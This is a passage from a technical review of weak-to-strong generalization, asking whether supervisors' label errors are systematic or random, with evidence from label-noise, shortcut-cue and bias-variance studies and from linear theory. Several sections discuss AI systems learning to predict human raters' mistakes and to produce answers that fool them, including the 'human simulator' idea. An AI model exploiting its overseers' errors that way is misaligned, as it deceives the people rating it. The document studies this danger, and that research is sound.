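The vote in the chess experiment also differs from the one in weak-to-strong training because thousands of people took part in it. An error that one player makes consistently still disappears if other players don't share it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, in a small artificial experiment with five experts. Each expert sorts inputs into ten classes using the correct linear rule with random changes to its weights. Every expert's errors are perfectly consistent, yet a student that learns from all five can beat the best of them when the experts differ enough. A student that learns from only one expert could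 copy that expert's rule exactly, as the students in Burns and colleagues' linear probe experiments largely did.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the many-supervisor case more closely. They distinguish three ways in which a student can outperform everyone it learns from:

- In skill denoising, the supervisors' errors differ and cancel out, as in the chess experiment.
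- Skill selection works even when the errors don't cancel, as long as people write more about what they know. Lawyers produce most of the text about law, so the common answer to a legal question may be right even though most people would get it wrong.
- In skill generalization, the student combines facts that no single supervisor knew together, and so answers questions that none of them could.

To test denoising, the researchers invented a large set of facts about people's occupations. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of these facts and believed a false version of every other one, with the person or occupation replaced at random. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature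 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

A supervisor who is right only one time in five is very weak, but the most common answer among 100 such experts is still right for a typical fact. About 20 of them give the right answer, and the other 80 are spread over so many false answers that none gets 20 votes.

The experts' errors were independent by design, though. Abreu and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely uncorrelated. If more than a quarter of the 80 ignorant experts believe the same false answer, it gets more than 20 votes and beats the true one.

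This remark counts against the hypothesis, which assumes that ignorance produces scattered errors. People who know little about a subject have often heard the same rumours about it, and when they have, weak supervisors make the systematic errors and experts avoid them. Skill selection could still help the student avoid these errors, but only because knowledgeable people write more about their own subjects. In weak-to-strong training, a single supervisor labels everything, including questions it knows nothing about. The nearest equivalent to skill selection would be to keep only the supervisor's confident labels, which works only if it is less confident when it is wrong.

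### Why human errors may be easy to learn

Many researchers care about the hypothesis because people would be at the strong end of the scale, so their errors would be more systematic. In item 20 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Developers commonly train AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly. According to Yudkowsky, the best way to predict those ratings is to predict the raters' mistakes as well. A system that predicted the ratings perfectly would give higher scores to answers that fool people than to answers that are right.

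Burns and colleagues discuss the same danger, using the term "human simulator" from earlier theoretical work. A student trained on human labels could learn to output what a person would say instead of its own best answer. They consider their experiments a weak test of this danger, because their large models had read a great deal of human writing but had not been trained to predict the errors of the much smaller models supervising them. Future models may be much better at predicting people, so the students' good results may be too optimistic.

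This warning is about familiarity as much as strength. If it is right, models learn human errors easily because they have read so much human writing, and they could imitate a novice's errors as easily as an expert's. The argument supports expecting learnable errors in human supervision, but it does not show that errors become more learnable as supervisors improve.

### Human labelling errors in practice

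The claim that human errors depend on the input can be tested by measurement. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Three people labelled each image. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, compared with 9.0% of labels chosen by majority vote.

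These figures suggest that the workers shared some of their errors. If each label independently had a 17.7% chance of being wrong, and the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the vote would be wrong on only about 6% of images. All three workers would have chosen the same wrong class for about three images in the collection. The published percentages imply that this happened for about 240, though the official label may be wrong for some of those.

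Wei and colleagues then tested whether the errors depend on the features of an image or only on its class. They used a trained network to divide each class into five groups of similar images, and compared how often each group received each wrong label. They did the same for artificial errors with the same overall rates of confusion between classes. The human errors varied between groups far more than the artificial ones, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about $10^{-36}$.

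Feature-dependent errors also harmed training more. The table compares ordinary image classifiers trained on the human labels with classifiers trained on the matched artificial errors. Training on correct labels gave 92.9% accuracy.

| Labels used for training | Share wrong | Accuracy with artificial errors | Accuracy with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
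| One worker's label per image | 17.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three was wrong | 40.2% | 86.7% | 77.7% |

With one worker's label per image, the artificial errors lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the human errors by about 8. But the difference depends heavily on how the student trains. One method, which discourages the network from memorising labels that contradict what it learned early on, scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with human errors than with artificial ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the gap under ordinary training was only 1.2 points.

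To find the reason, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, tested which wrong labels a network learns as a pattern and which it only memorises. They trained 1,500 networks on the one-worker labels, each time leaving out a different random part of a set of test cases. If networks predict an image's wrong label even when that image was left out of training, they must have learned the error from other images. This happened visibly more often with human errors than with artificial ones, which the networks often failed to learn at all.

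The errors the networks had learned this way fell in tight clusters of similar pictures. For example, most of the deer in one cluster were labeled "horse". Some of them look like moose, which have no class of their own. Lim and colleagues then created artificial errors in clusters like these. At an error rate of 35% on CIFAR-10, these errors lowered the accuracy of training methods by 4.5 to 9 points more than errors placed near the boundary between classes did.

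This is good evidence that human errors can be systematic in the sense that matters most for weak-to-strong training, because students learned them. But neither group of researchers compared skilled labellers with unskilled ones. The workers earned three cents for labelling ten blurry pictures, and a moose at that resolution might mislead a careful expert as well as a careless worker. The results would support a shift from random to systematic errors only if learnable errors made up a larger share of mistakes among more accurate labellers.

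### Replies to the argument about human raters

Online discussions of item 20 have focused partly on an experiment in which image classifiers learned well from very noisy labels, even when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse. Critics cited this as evidence against item 20. Its defenders answered that the correct label had still been the most frequent one. Accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when a wrong label became equally frequent. The defenders read item 20 as being about questions where people's most common answer is wrong, so that a student that learns from those answers will be wrong too.

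The critics countered that an error people make often, but less than half the time, is also regular and easy to describe, so item 20 should have predicted harm from it too. The arithmetic of voting supports the defenders here, since such errors needn't change which label is most frequent. But that doesn't explain why accuracy also declined before the labels tied. One participant suggested that the classifiers had too little data to average out the noise.

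The disagreement is then about how often the most common human answer is wrong. It can be wrong for whole categories. Wei and colleagues found that the label workers chose most often for pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100 was incorrect. The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the results of Burns and colleagues. Defenders estimated that most of a student's errors were copied from its supervisor, while critics stressed that larger students copied fewer.

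Another reply is that people might not err systematically at all once a task is far beyond them. Someone who cannot grasp the consequences of either of two actions will choose between them more or less at random, which agrees with the hypothesis about very weak supervisors. But averaging random answers to a yes-or-no question does not recover the right one. The person who raised this point expected developers to stop collecting such labels and give the system general instructions instead. Systematic human errors would then be a problem mainly when people understand a task well enough to have an opinion but not well enough to see why it is wrong.

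More hopefully, a student might predict the label and the truth separately. A student that has learned that people overrate flattery could predict a high score for a flattering answer without counting the flattery in its estimate of the answer's true quality. Its skill at predicting human errors would then help it correct them. But training on labels alone doesn't reward these corrections, because a student that outputs its prediction of the label always fits the data at least as well as one that outputs its prediction of the truth.

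Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) treats systematic errors as the hardest case in supervising advanced AI. It distinguishes noisy oversight, for instance when experts disagree about a difficult problem, from oversight with systematic errors, such as those that come from human mistakes. Its example of noise involves experts, so high ability does not guarantee that a supervisor's errors are systematic. Its formal description uses a true reward $R^*$, which nobody can observe, and the reward $R$ that the overseers give. The difference $R-R^*$ may be harmless, but a model that understands human error well enough to predict it can learn to exploit it.

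To study this situation, Anthropic proposes that researchers take a task with a known correct reward, add systematic errors to the reward, and make sure the model understands them, for example by describing some of them in its instructions. They would then train the model on the faulty reward, with or without some method for improving the oversight, and score it on the correct one. This could show which methods protect a model from errors it can predict, but not which supervisors make such errors, because the researchers add the errors themselves. Anthropic also proposes experiments with overseers of varying scales, which would be more useful for learning which supervisors make them.

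## The case that small supervisors are systematic and large ones can be erratic

The opposite view is that weak supervisors typically make systematic errors, like the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. A small model lacks the capacity for the right rule, so it learns a cruder one and errs wherever that rule fails. A large model can represent the right rule, and its remaining errors are slips on long or difficult problems, which may vary between attempts. If this is right, the learnable share $s$ starts high and falls as supervisors grow stronger.

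The view combines a claim about small models with a claim about large ones, and either could be true without the other.

### Why limited capacity produces bias

The claim about small models comes from classical statistics. Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Let $f_\varepsilon(x)$ be the output of one such model, where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything that chance decided during training, and let $y$ be the correct value. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

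$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(y-f_\varepsilon(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f_\varepsilon(x)]-y\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(f_\varepsilon(x)-\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f_\varepsilon(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average model and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the individual models around their average.

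Fitting a straight line to points that lie along a curve gives high bias and low variance. Every sample produces nearly the same line, and all the lines miss the curve in the same places. A very flexible function can follow the curve, but it also fits the noise in each sample, so it has low bias and high variance. On this account, a small supervisor resembles the straight line. This classical account is less reliable for large networks, since Hägele and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that variance can first rise with network size and then fall.

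Burns and colleagues similarly wrote that weak labels contain a specific form of bias, which results from the supervisor's lack of capability. Most methods for removing bias assume that researchers know what it is, for example that a model does worse on a particular minority group. They considered this case particularly difficult because nobody knows the bias in advance.

The crude rules that small models use often depend on shallow cues, such as the length of a text, the words two sentences share, the position of an answer in a list, or the most common class. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time and wrong on every "no". Burns and colleagues largely prevented this by balancing the classes. Rules this simple should be easy for a stronger student to represent, and students did fit errors on the longest examples sooner than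 they fit a real supervisor's errors.

### Shallow cues in small and large models

Word overlap misleads small models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports results for BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 84.6% of ordinary test items. It was right on only 9.5% of pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". That score is too far below the 50% expected from guessing for the errors to be random.

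Training the same network to discount the shortcuts the researchers had identified raised the figure to 54.3%, though with a large spread. So the network could mostly stop relying on the cue, but it then did little better than chance on these pairs and had not clearly learned the right rule.

The shift hypothesis needs the weakest supervisors to be close to guessing, but a model can appear to be guessing, judging by its accuracy, when it isn't. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare two things, such as the lengths of two rivers. They asked each question in six wordings, with the two things in both orders, and separately asked the models for the numbers being compared, such as each river's length.

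The smallest models were barely more accurate than chance, but their choices were predictable. A simple statistical model predicted them from three cues: which thing came first in the question, which was more popular online, and which had a name closer in meaning to words like "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted choices more accurately than the models' own numerical answers did.

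Order had the strongest effect. On a subset with balanced cues, Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model favoured. A model that is right on two thirds of those questions and one third of the others would have an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing, even though it picks its favoured position two times out of three.

Lehmann and colleagues also counted choices that contradicted both the cues and the model's own numbers. If the cues and numbers agreed half the time, choosing by coin toss would contradict both on about a quarter of all questions. The researchers found few such choices, especially in the larger models, so neither small nor large models were very erratic on this task.

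Larger models relied more on their numbers and tended to fall back on cues when the two numbers were close. The smallest models used cues almost regardless of how close the numbers were. In models with 32 billion parameters, the gap between the numbers was about 0.8 standard deviations larger when the model followed its numbers than when it followed the cues. In models with 1 billion parameters, it was only 0.04 standard deviations larger.

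The position of the correct answer also affects models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer in the same position in every question and repeated the test for each of the four positions. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. All models answered at temperature 0.

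| Model | Question only | Five solved examples first | Question only, reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
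| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model stands out, but the trend is uneven above 8 billion parameters, perhaps partly because the 30- and 235-billion-parameter models use only some of their parameters for each word. Reasoning before answering removed most of the difference between small and large models in English. In four other languages, the gap even with reasoning averaged 18.1 points for the smallest model, compared with 9.2 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V4.

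Larger models are not always less influenced by cues. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added misleading hints to questions and found that larger models in the same family kept their original answers more often overall. On moral questions from MMLU, however, the hints swayed 66.4% of answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 82.1% from a 14-billion-parameter one. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that larger models did not reliably spread the correct answers more evenly across positions, though writing questions is a different task from labelling them.

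These measurements support the claim about small models, but apart from the BERT result, they come from models that the researchers only prompted. A supervisor in weak-to-strong training has usually been fine-tuned on correct labels, which should weaken a preference for, say, the first option if the correct answers are spread evenly. The student can also learn a position error only if it sees the options in the same order as the supervisor did, because the wrong labels no longer follow position once the options are reshuffled.

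### Measuring how erratic a model is

For large models, the main evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues, who use bias and variance in a different sense from the classical one. They question one fixed model repeatedly instead of retraining it, so variance here comes from differences between its answers. For a set of questions $q_i$, the formula for error-incoherence is

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i\big(\text{bias}^2(q_i)+\text{variance}(q_i)\big)}$$

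For multiple-choice questions, the split requires a measure of distance between answers. The researchers mainly used one based on the logarithms of probabilities and found similar patterns with the Brier score, which is easier to calculate by hand. The Brier score represents an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer's list. A wrong answer therefore scores 2 and a right one scores 0.

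Take a question with options A to D, where A is correct. The table shows the split for five patterns of repeated answers.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 25%, B 75% | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A 70%, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

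The first model makes a purely systematic error. The third guesses, but its error-incoherence is only 0.5. The measure approaches 1 when a model is usually right and occasionally slips. If a model is right with probability $p$ and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, its error-incoherence on this version is $(1+2p)/3$, which rises as the model improves even though its errors stay equally random. An increase with model size may therefore mean only that larger models are right more often, without their wrong answers being any more scattered.

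### Easy questions, hard questions and size

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which reasoned before answering. They used 5,700 MMLU questions and collected 30 answers to each, three with each of ten sets of solved examples in the prompt. They sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so they treated reasoning length as a measure of difficulty.

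Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell faster on easy questions than on hard ones. As a result, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions its share stayed about the same or grew, though the trend was noisy. Results were similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest MMLU questions, they were similar for Gemma 3 models but not for Llama 3 models.

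On easy questions, the result supports the shift view, because a large model's remaining errors are mostly consistent. Only the hard questions support the opposite view. Hard questions may matter more for weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor is by design working on a task it finds difficult. But accuracy also improved fastest on the hardest questions, so the arithmetic described above could explain some of the increase in error-incoherence there.

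RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results on size are mixed at best. Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth, and Qwen3's upward slopes looked like noise to RobertM. RobertM also pointed out that a broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer.

In the comments on that post, one of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but replied that two of the study's three settings showed a clear increase. One of those was a survey in which people ranked animals, institutions, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and coherence. It measured people's impressions, so it isn't evidence about label errors. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They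 regard as most robust their finding that errors vary more on questions where models reason for longer.

Even that pattern may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. If so, the "hardest" group contains many questions with several defensible answers, and any model would vary more there. This could explain why the groups differ, but not why larger models would vary relatively more within one group.

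### Models that imitate an optimiser

In the study's remaining setting, which uses neither exam questions nor sampling, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that lowers the value of a function step by step. The transformers had 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The optimiser walks downhill on a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl curved 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another, which makes the path to the bottom hard to follow. The training data consisted of 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps, with positions and steps written as digits.

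Each trained model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance between the average endpoint and the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the spread of the endpoints. As models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error. Smaller models stalled when they could no longer follow the path, which limited their variance.

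RobertM objected that the small models' bias shows a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. This objection matters for the study's original question of whether future AI systems will pursue unintended goals, but not for the capacity argument, which is about this kind of inability.

The models always wrote the most probable digit, so a given starting point always led to the same endpoint, and all the variance came from differences between inputs. The experiment resembles supervision in this respect, because a student sees only this kind of variation when its supervisor labels each item once. But these models are tiny, and their errors build up over thousands of steps, whereas many supervisors produce a label in a single step. The researchers also did not train students on the results.

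### When one fixed label still behaves as noise

The multiple-choice results do not apply directly to supervisors. The supervisor models that Burns and colleagues used would have given the same labels if asked again. If a supervisor does sample its answers, each label is just one of the answers it could have given, and that label stays fixed in the training data.

A fixed draw can still average out if other items have separate draws. Suppose a supervisor has a 30% chance of being wrong about some type of question, and the student trains on 100 questions of that type. If each question has a separate draw, about 70 labels are right and the student can learn the correct answer. If a single draw decides all 100, there is a 70% chance that every label is right and a 30% chance that every label is wrong. The expected error rate is the same in both cases, but errors can't average out across the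 questions when they all share one draw.

When a supervisor samples each answer separately, the student can learn about as well from one label on each of many similar questions as from many labels on one question, provided that the right answer is the most common. A reasoning model at temperature 0 may come close to this. It follows a single chain of reasoning, and a small change in the question's wording can change that reasoning, so its errors could depend on the input in ways that no student can predict.

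Some of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured would become bias in a supervisor. They varied the solved examples in the prompt and counted the resulting changes as variance. A supervisor normally uses one prompt for the whole dataset, so any bias the prompt produces affects every label. This bias can be large. Li and colleagues found that adding five solved examples increased the smallest model's gap between positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

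All labels also share the supervisor's training run. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. They report how often two runs agreed and how often both were right. For tasks with two possible answers, these figures also reveal how often a second run repeated the first run's mistakes:

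| Task | Average error rate | Share of one run's mistakes that another run repeated |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 15% | 83% |
| QNLI: whether a sentence answers a question | 5% | 71% |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 32% | 67% |
| COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect | 27% | 40% |

If mistakes were independent between runs, the last column would match the error rate. On the first three tasks, most mistakes instead recurred after retraining. COPA is less informative because some runs learned the task much less well than others, with a standard deviation in accuracy of about 13 points. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show a trend across sizes.

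The mistakes that don't survive retraining are accidents of one run, and they behave like noise if the student has too little data to learn them as a pattern. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive this for a simple linear case. The supervisor has $d$ adjustable weights, and chance in its training makes its outputs vary with variance $B$. The student is far larger and trains on $n$ labels, with $n<d$. As all these numbers grow, the misfit on new inputs approaches

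$$B\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right).$$

With a quarter as many labels as weights, the misfit is three quarters of $B$. It shrinks towards zero as the number of labels $n$ approaches the number of weights $d$, where the student copies the accidents almost completely. The student can represent the accidents at any $n$, and fails to copy them fully at smaller $n$ only because it has too few labels.

Xu, Yao and colleagues also ran weak-to-strong training experiments in which GPT-2 and Qwen models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned several copies of each small model on separate parts of the data. Students that learned from the copies' averaged predictions had a lower test loss than students of a single copy, mainly because their variance was lower. But bias was much larger than variance in the students' errors, so most of the error did not come from chance differences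 between runs. This fits the claim that small supervisors are systematic, but the experiments don't test whether large ones can be erratic, because the researchers varied the student's size and kept the supervisor the same within each model family.

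## The case that it depends on what the student can learn

In both the shift view and the opposite view, the pattern in a supervisor's errors depends only on the supervisor. In the third view, it also depends on the student, because one student may learn a mistake that averages out for another. The support for this is mostly mathematical. If the student is simple enough, researchers can calculate exactly which part of a supervisor's error remains in the student after training.

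### Splitting the supervisor's error in two

Suppose the labels are numbers, such as grades for essays. Let $f(x)$ be the correct grade for essay $x$, and let the supervisor give the grade $g(x)=f(x)+e(x)$, where $e$ is its error. The student has a fixed set of features and predicts a weighted sum of them. With unlimited data and squared loss, training finds the weighted sum closest to the supervisor's labels. This is the projection of $g$ onto the functions the student can represent, written $Pg$.

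Projection is linear, so $Pg=Pf+Pe$. If the student can represent the correct grades, then $Pf=f$ and the trained student predicts $f+Pe$. It has inherited the part $Pe$ of the supervisor's error and dropped the rest. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}_{\text{supervisor's error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Pe)^2]}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(e-Pe)^2]}_{\text{misfit}}$$

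The last term is also the student's misfit, the average squared disagreement between the trained student and its labels, so the student improves on its supervisor by exactly that amount.

For example, a supervisor might give long essays three points too many and short ones three too few, and also add a point for formal language and take one off for informal language. If half the essays are long, and half of each length are formal, its errors are 4, 2, −2 and −4 equally often, and the average squared error is 10. Neither length nor formality is correlated with the correct grade. The table compares four students that can all represent the correct grade and differ only in whether they can also detect length and formality.

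| What the student can also detect | Inherited error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 1 |
| Formality | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

The supervisor is the same in every row, but the learnable share of its squared error ranges from none to all. A more capable student is not necessarily safer, because richer features let it represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. In the linear probe experiments by Burns and colleagues, the students could represent their supervisors completely and hardly improved on them.

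Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved more generally that, for any supervisor, the student's gain is at least its misfit whenever the set of functions the student chooses from is convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. There, misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

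These results require a student that can represent the correct answers at least approximately. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models very little data to learn features from, and the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one.

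### Why the supervisor's errors alone do not settle it

Li and Cai proved that even if a researcher knows the size of every supervisor's error and how strongly each pair of errors is correlated, the student could still inherit any amount of the error, from none to all of it, provided there are enough directions both inside and outside the student's reach. In a simulation with structured errors, supervisors' accuracy correlated only weakly with their value to the student, with a rank correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.70 when the errors spread evenly over all directions.

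Calculating the size of the error that the student inherits, $Pg-f$, requires some knowledge of the correct answers $f$. With only unlabelled data, we can train the student on the supervisor's labels and measure the misfit, which is the part of the error that the student dropped.

If the student might be unable to represent $f$, unlabelled data may not reveal whether it improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained student. Only the correct answers differ, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one world (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 versus 11.25).

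Researchers can measure the error a student inherits from its supervisor if they have a limited number of correct labels, as they do in weak-to-strong experiments. People supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would have no such labels, so they could not measure this error.

### Errors from noisy training data

Theoretical predictions about what happens as supervisors grow stronger depend on where their errors come from. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies supervisors that are capable of the task but have learned it from a limited number of noisy labels. A different sample of labels would have produced different errors, so the errors are variance in the classical sense.

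Suppose the supervisor's features span $d_w$ directions and the student's span $d_s$. Let $d_{sw}$ be their overlap, which counts shared directions and gives partial credit for partly aligned ones. If the student trains on $N$ of the supervisor's labels, their formulas imply that it inherits this share of the supervisor's variance:

$$\frac{d_{sw}+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{sw})}{d_w}$$

In the shared directions, the student copies all of the supervisor's noise, however many labels it is trained on. In the other directions, the noise looks unrelated to anything the student can detect, so it shrinks as $N$ grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. If the supervisor uses the shape of the body and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes are almost independent of the logos and average out.

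The overlap can greatly affect the inherited share. In the paper's simulations, the supervisor had 200 directions and the student had 100. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an inherited share of 14.5% when the overlap is 10 and 50.5% when it is 90. With unlimited labels, the shares would still be 5% and 45%.

This would explain a shift from random to systematic errors if small supervisors relied on features the student doesn't use and larger ones used more of the student's features. Dong and colleagues estimated this overlap in features for real networks, but we can't tell from their estimates whether it grows with the size of the supervisor. In one experiment, five image classifiers of increasing depth supervised a student that estimated people's ages from photographs. The networks had different numbers of features, so the researchers matched them using a random rotation, which would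 hide any real alignment.

If two sets of features are unrelated, the expected overlap after such a rotation is $d_sd_w/D$, where $D$ is the total number of features in whichever network has fewer. For the shallowest supervisor, this is 443 × 194 / 512 = 167.9, and the researchers report 167.6. Their other four figures agree with the formula to within 0.3. The estimates therefore reflect how many features and directions each network has, and don't measure whether the networks use the same ones.

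Their overlap figures for language models fall from 81 to 9 as supervisors grow from 4 to 41 million parameters. The researchers compared larger supervisors with the student in a larger space, which lowers the overlap by itself, so the drop may not be evidence against a shift.

### Errors from what the supervisor cannot represent

A supervisor can also be wrong because it lacks something. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this case. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be approximate projections onto what the supervisor and the student can represent, and let $y$ be the list of correct labels. The supervisor misses $(I-P_w)y$, the part of the labels outside its reach. Of this, the student inherits

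$$P_s(I-P_w)\,y,$$

the part that the student could have learned from correct labels but the supervisor could not. A stronger supervisor misses less, so it tends to leave less for the student to inherit.

Their simplest example has a supervisor that sees the correct answer $y$ only through a noisy cue,

$$q=\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta,$$

where $y$ and $\zeta$ are independent and have variance 1. One can think of $\zeta$ as the background of a photograph, which affects the cue but has nothing to do with the object. The best prediction from the cue is about $0.6y+0.49\zeta$, so the supervisor's error is $-0.4y+0.49\zeta$. Its squared size is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. A student whose features contain $y$ but not $\zeta$ keeps the first part and drops the second, which leaves an error of 0.16. A student that could also detect the background would inherit the full 0.40.

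In Xue and colleagues' version, the first student reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, including the part due to the background, but it does so using features that have hardly any effect on new examples. A close fit to the training labels is therefore weak evidence that a student has inherited the supervisor's errors.

A higher-quality cue makes the supervisor stronger. If the cue's quality is $\eta$ instead of 0.6, the supervisor's squared error is $1-\eta$ and the student inherits $(1-\eta)^2$, a share of $1-\eta$. The inherited share therefore falls as the supervisor grows stronger, from 90% at $\eta=0.1$ to 10% at $\eta=0.9$, which is the reverse of the shift hypothesis.

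Xue and colleagues tested the theory on real models by turning it into a score that requires no labels. The score measures how much the student can represent that the supervisor cannot, in the direction where that difference is largest. In each of three settings, they used the same student and varied the supervisor. In the first, 150 small transformers supervised a model of molecules. In the second, 22 models that convert text into lists of numbers supervised another such model. Training adjusted only a final layer in both of these settings. In the third, 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B, and training fine-tuned the whole student. The score correlated strongly with the student's final error in all three.

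This is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond linear students. It doesn't show that the learnable share falls, because the researchers compared the score with the student's total error, not with the part of the supervisor's error that the student repeated. The score also has adjustable settings for which features count and how strongly training restrains the student.

The two theories disagree about overlap because they concern different errors. As the supervisor's features cover more of the student's, the supervisor misses less, but the student copies more of its noise. Which effect is stronger depends on the mixture of errors. In Xu, Yao and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, bias made up most of the students' error. This suggests that what the supervisor misses matters more than the noise the student copies, at least for small language models on that task.

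### Directions that the student learns slowly

So far, the student has either been able to represent a direction or not. Real networks learn some directions quickly and others slowly, so a student can avoid an error it could represent if training stops soon enough. In the linear case, after training for a time $t$, the student has copied a fraction

$$1-e^{-\psi t}$$

of the supervisor's output in a direction whose strength in the student's features is $\psi$. At $t=5$ it has copied 99% of the output in a direction with $\psi=1$, but only 5% in one with $\psi=0.01$. This is called spectral filtering, after the spectrum, or list, of these strengths. It helps if the correct answers lie mainly in strong directions and the supervisor's errors in weak ones.

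In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate the effect for networks with one layer of fixed, random neurons and a trained output layer. The supervisor's strength is its number of neurons. The supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from its limited size. The student has infinitely many neurons.

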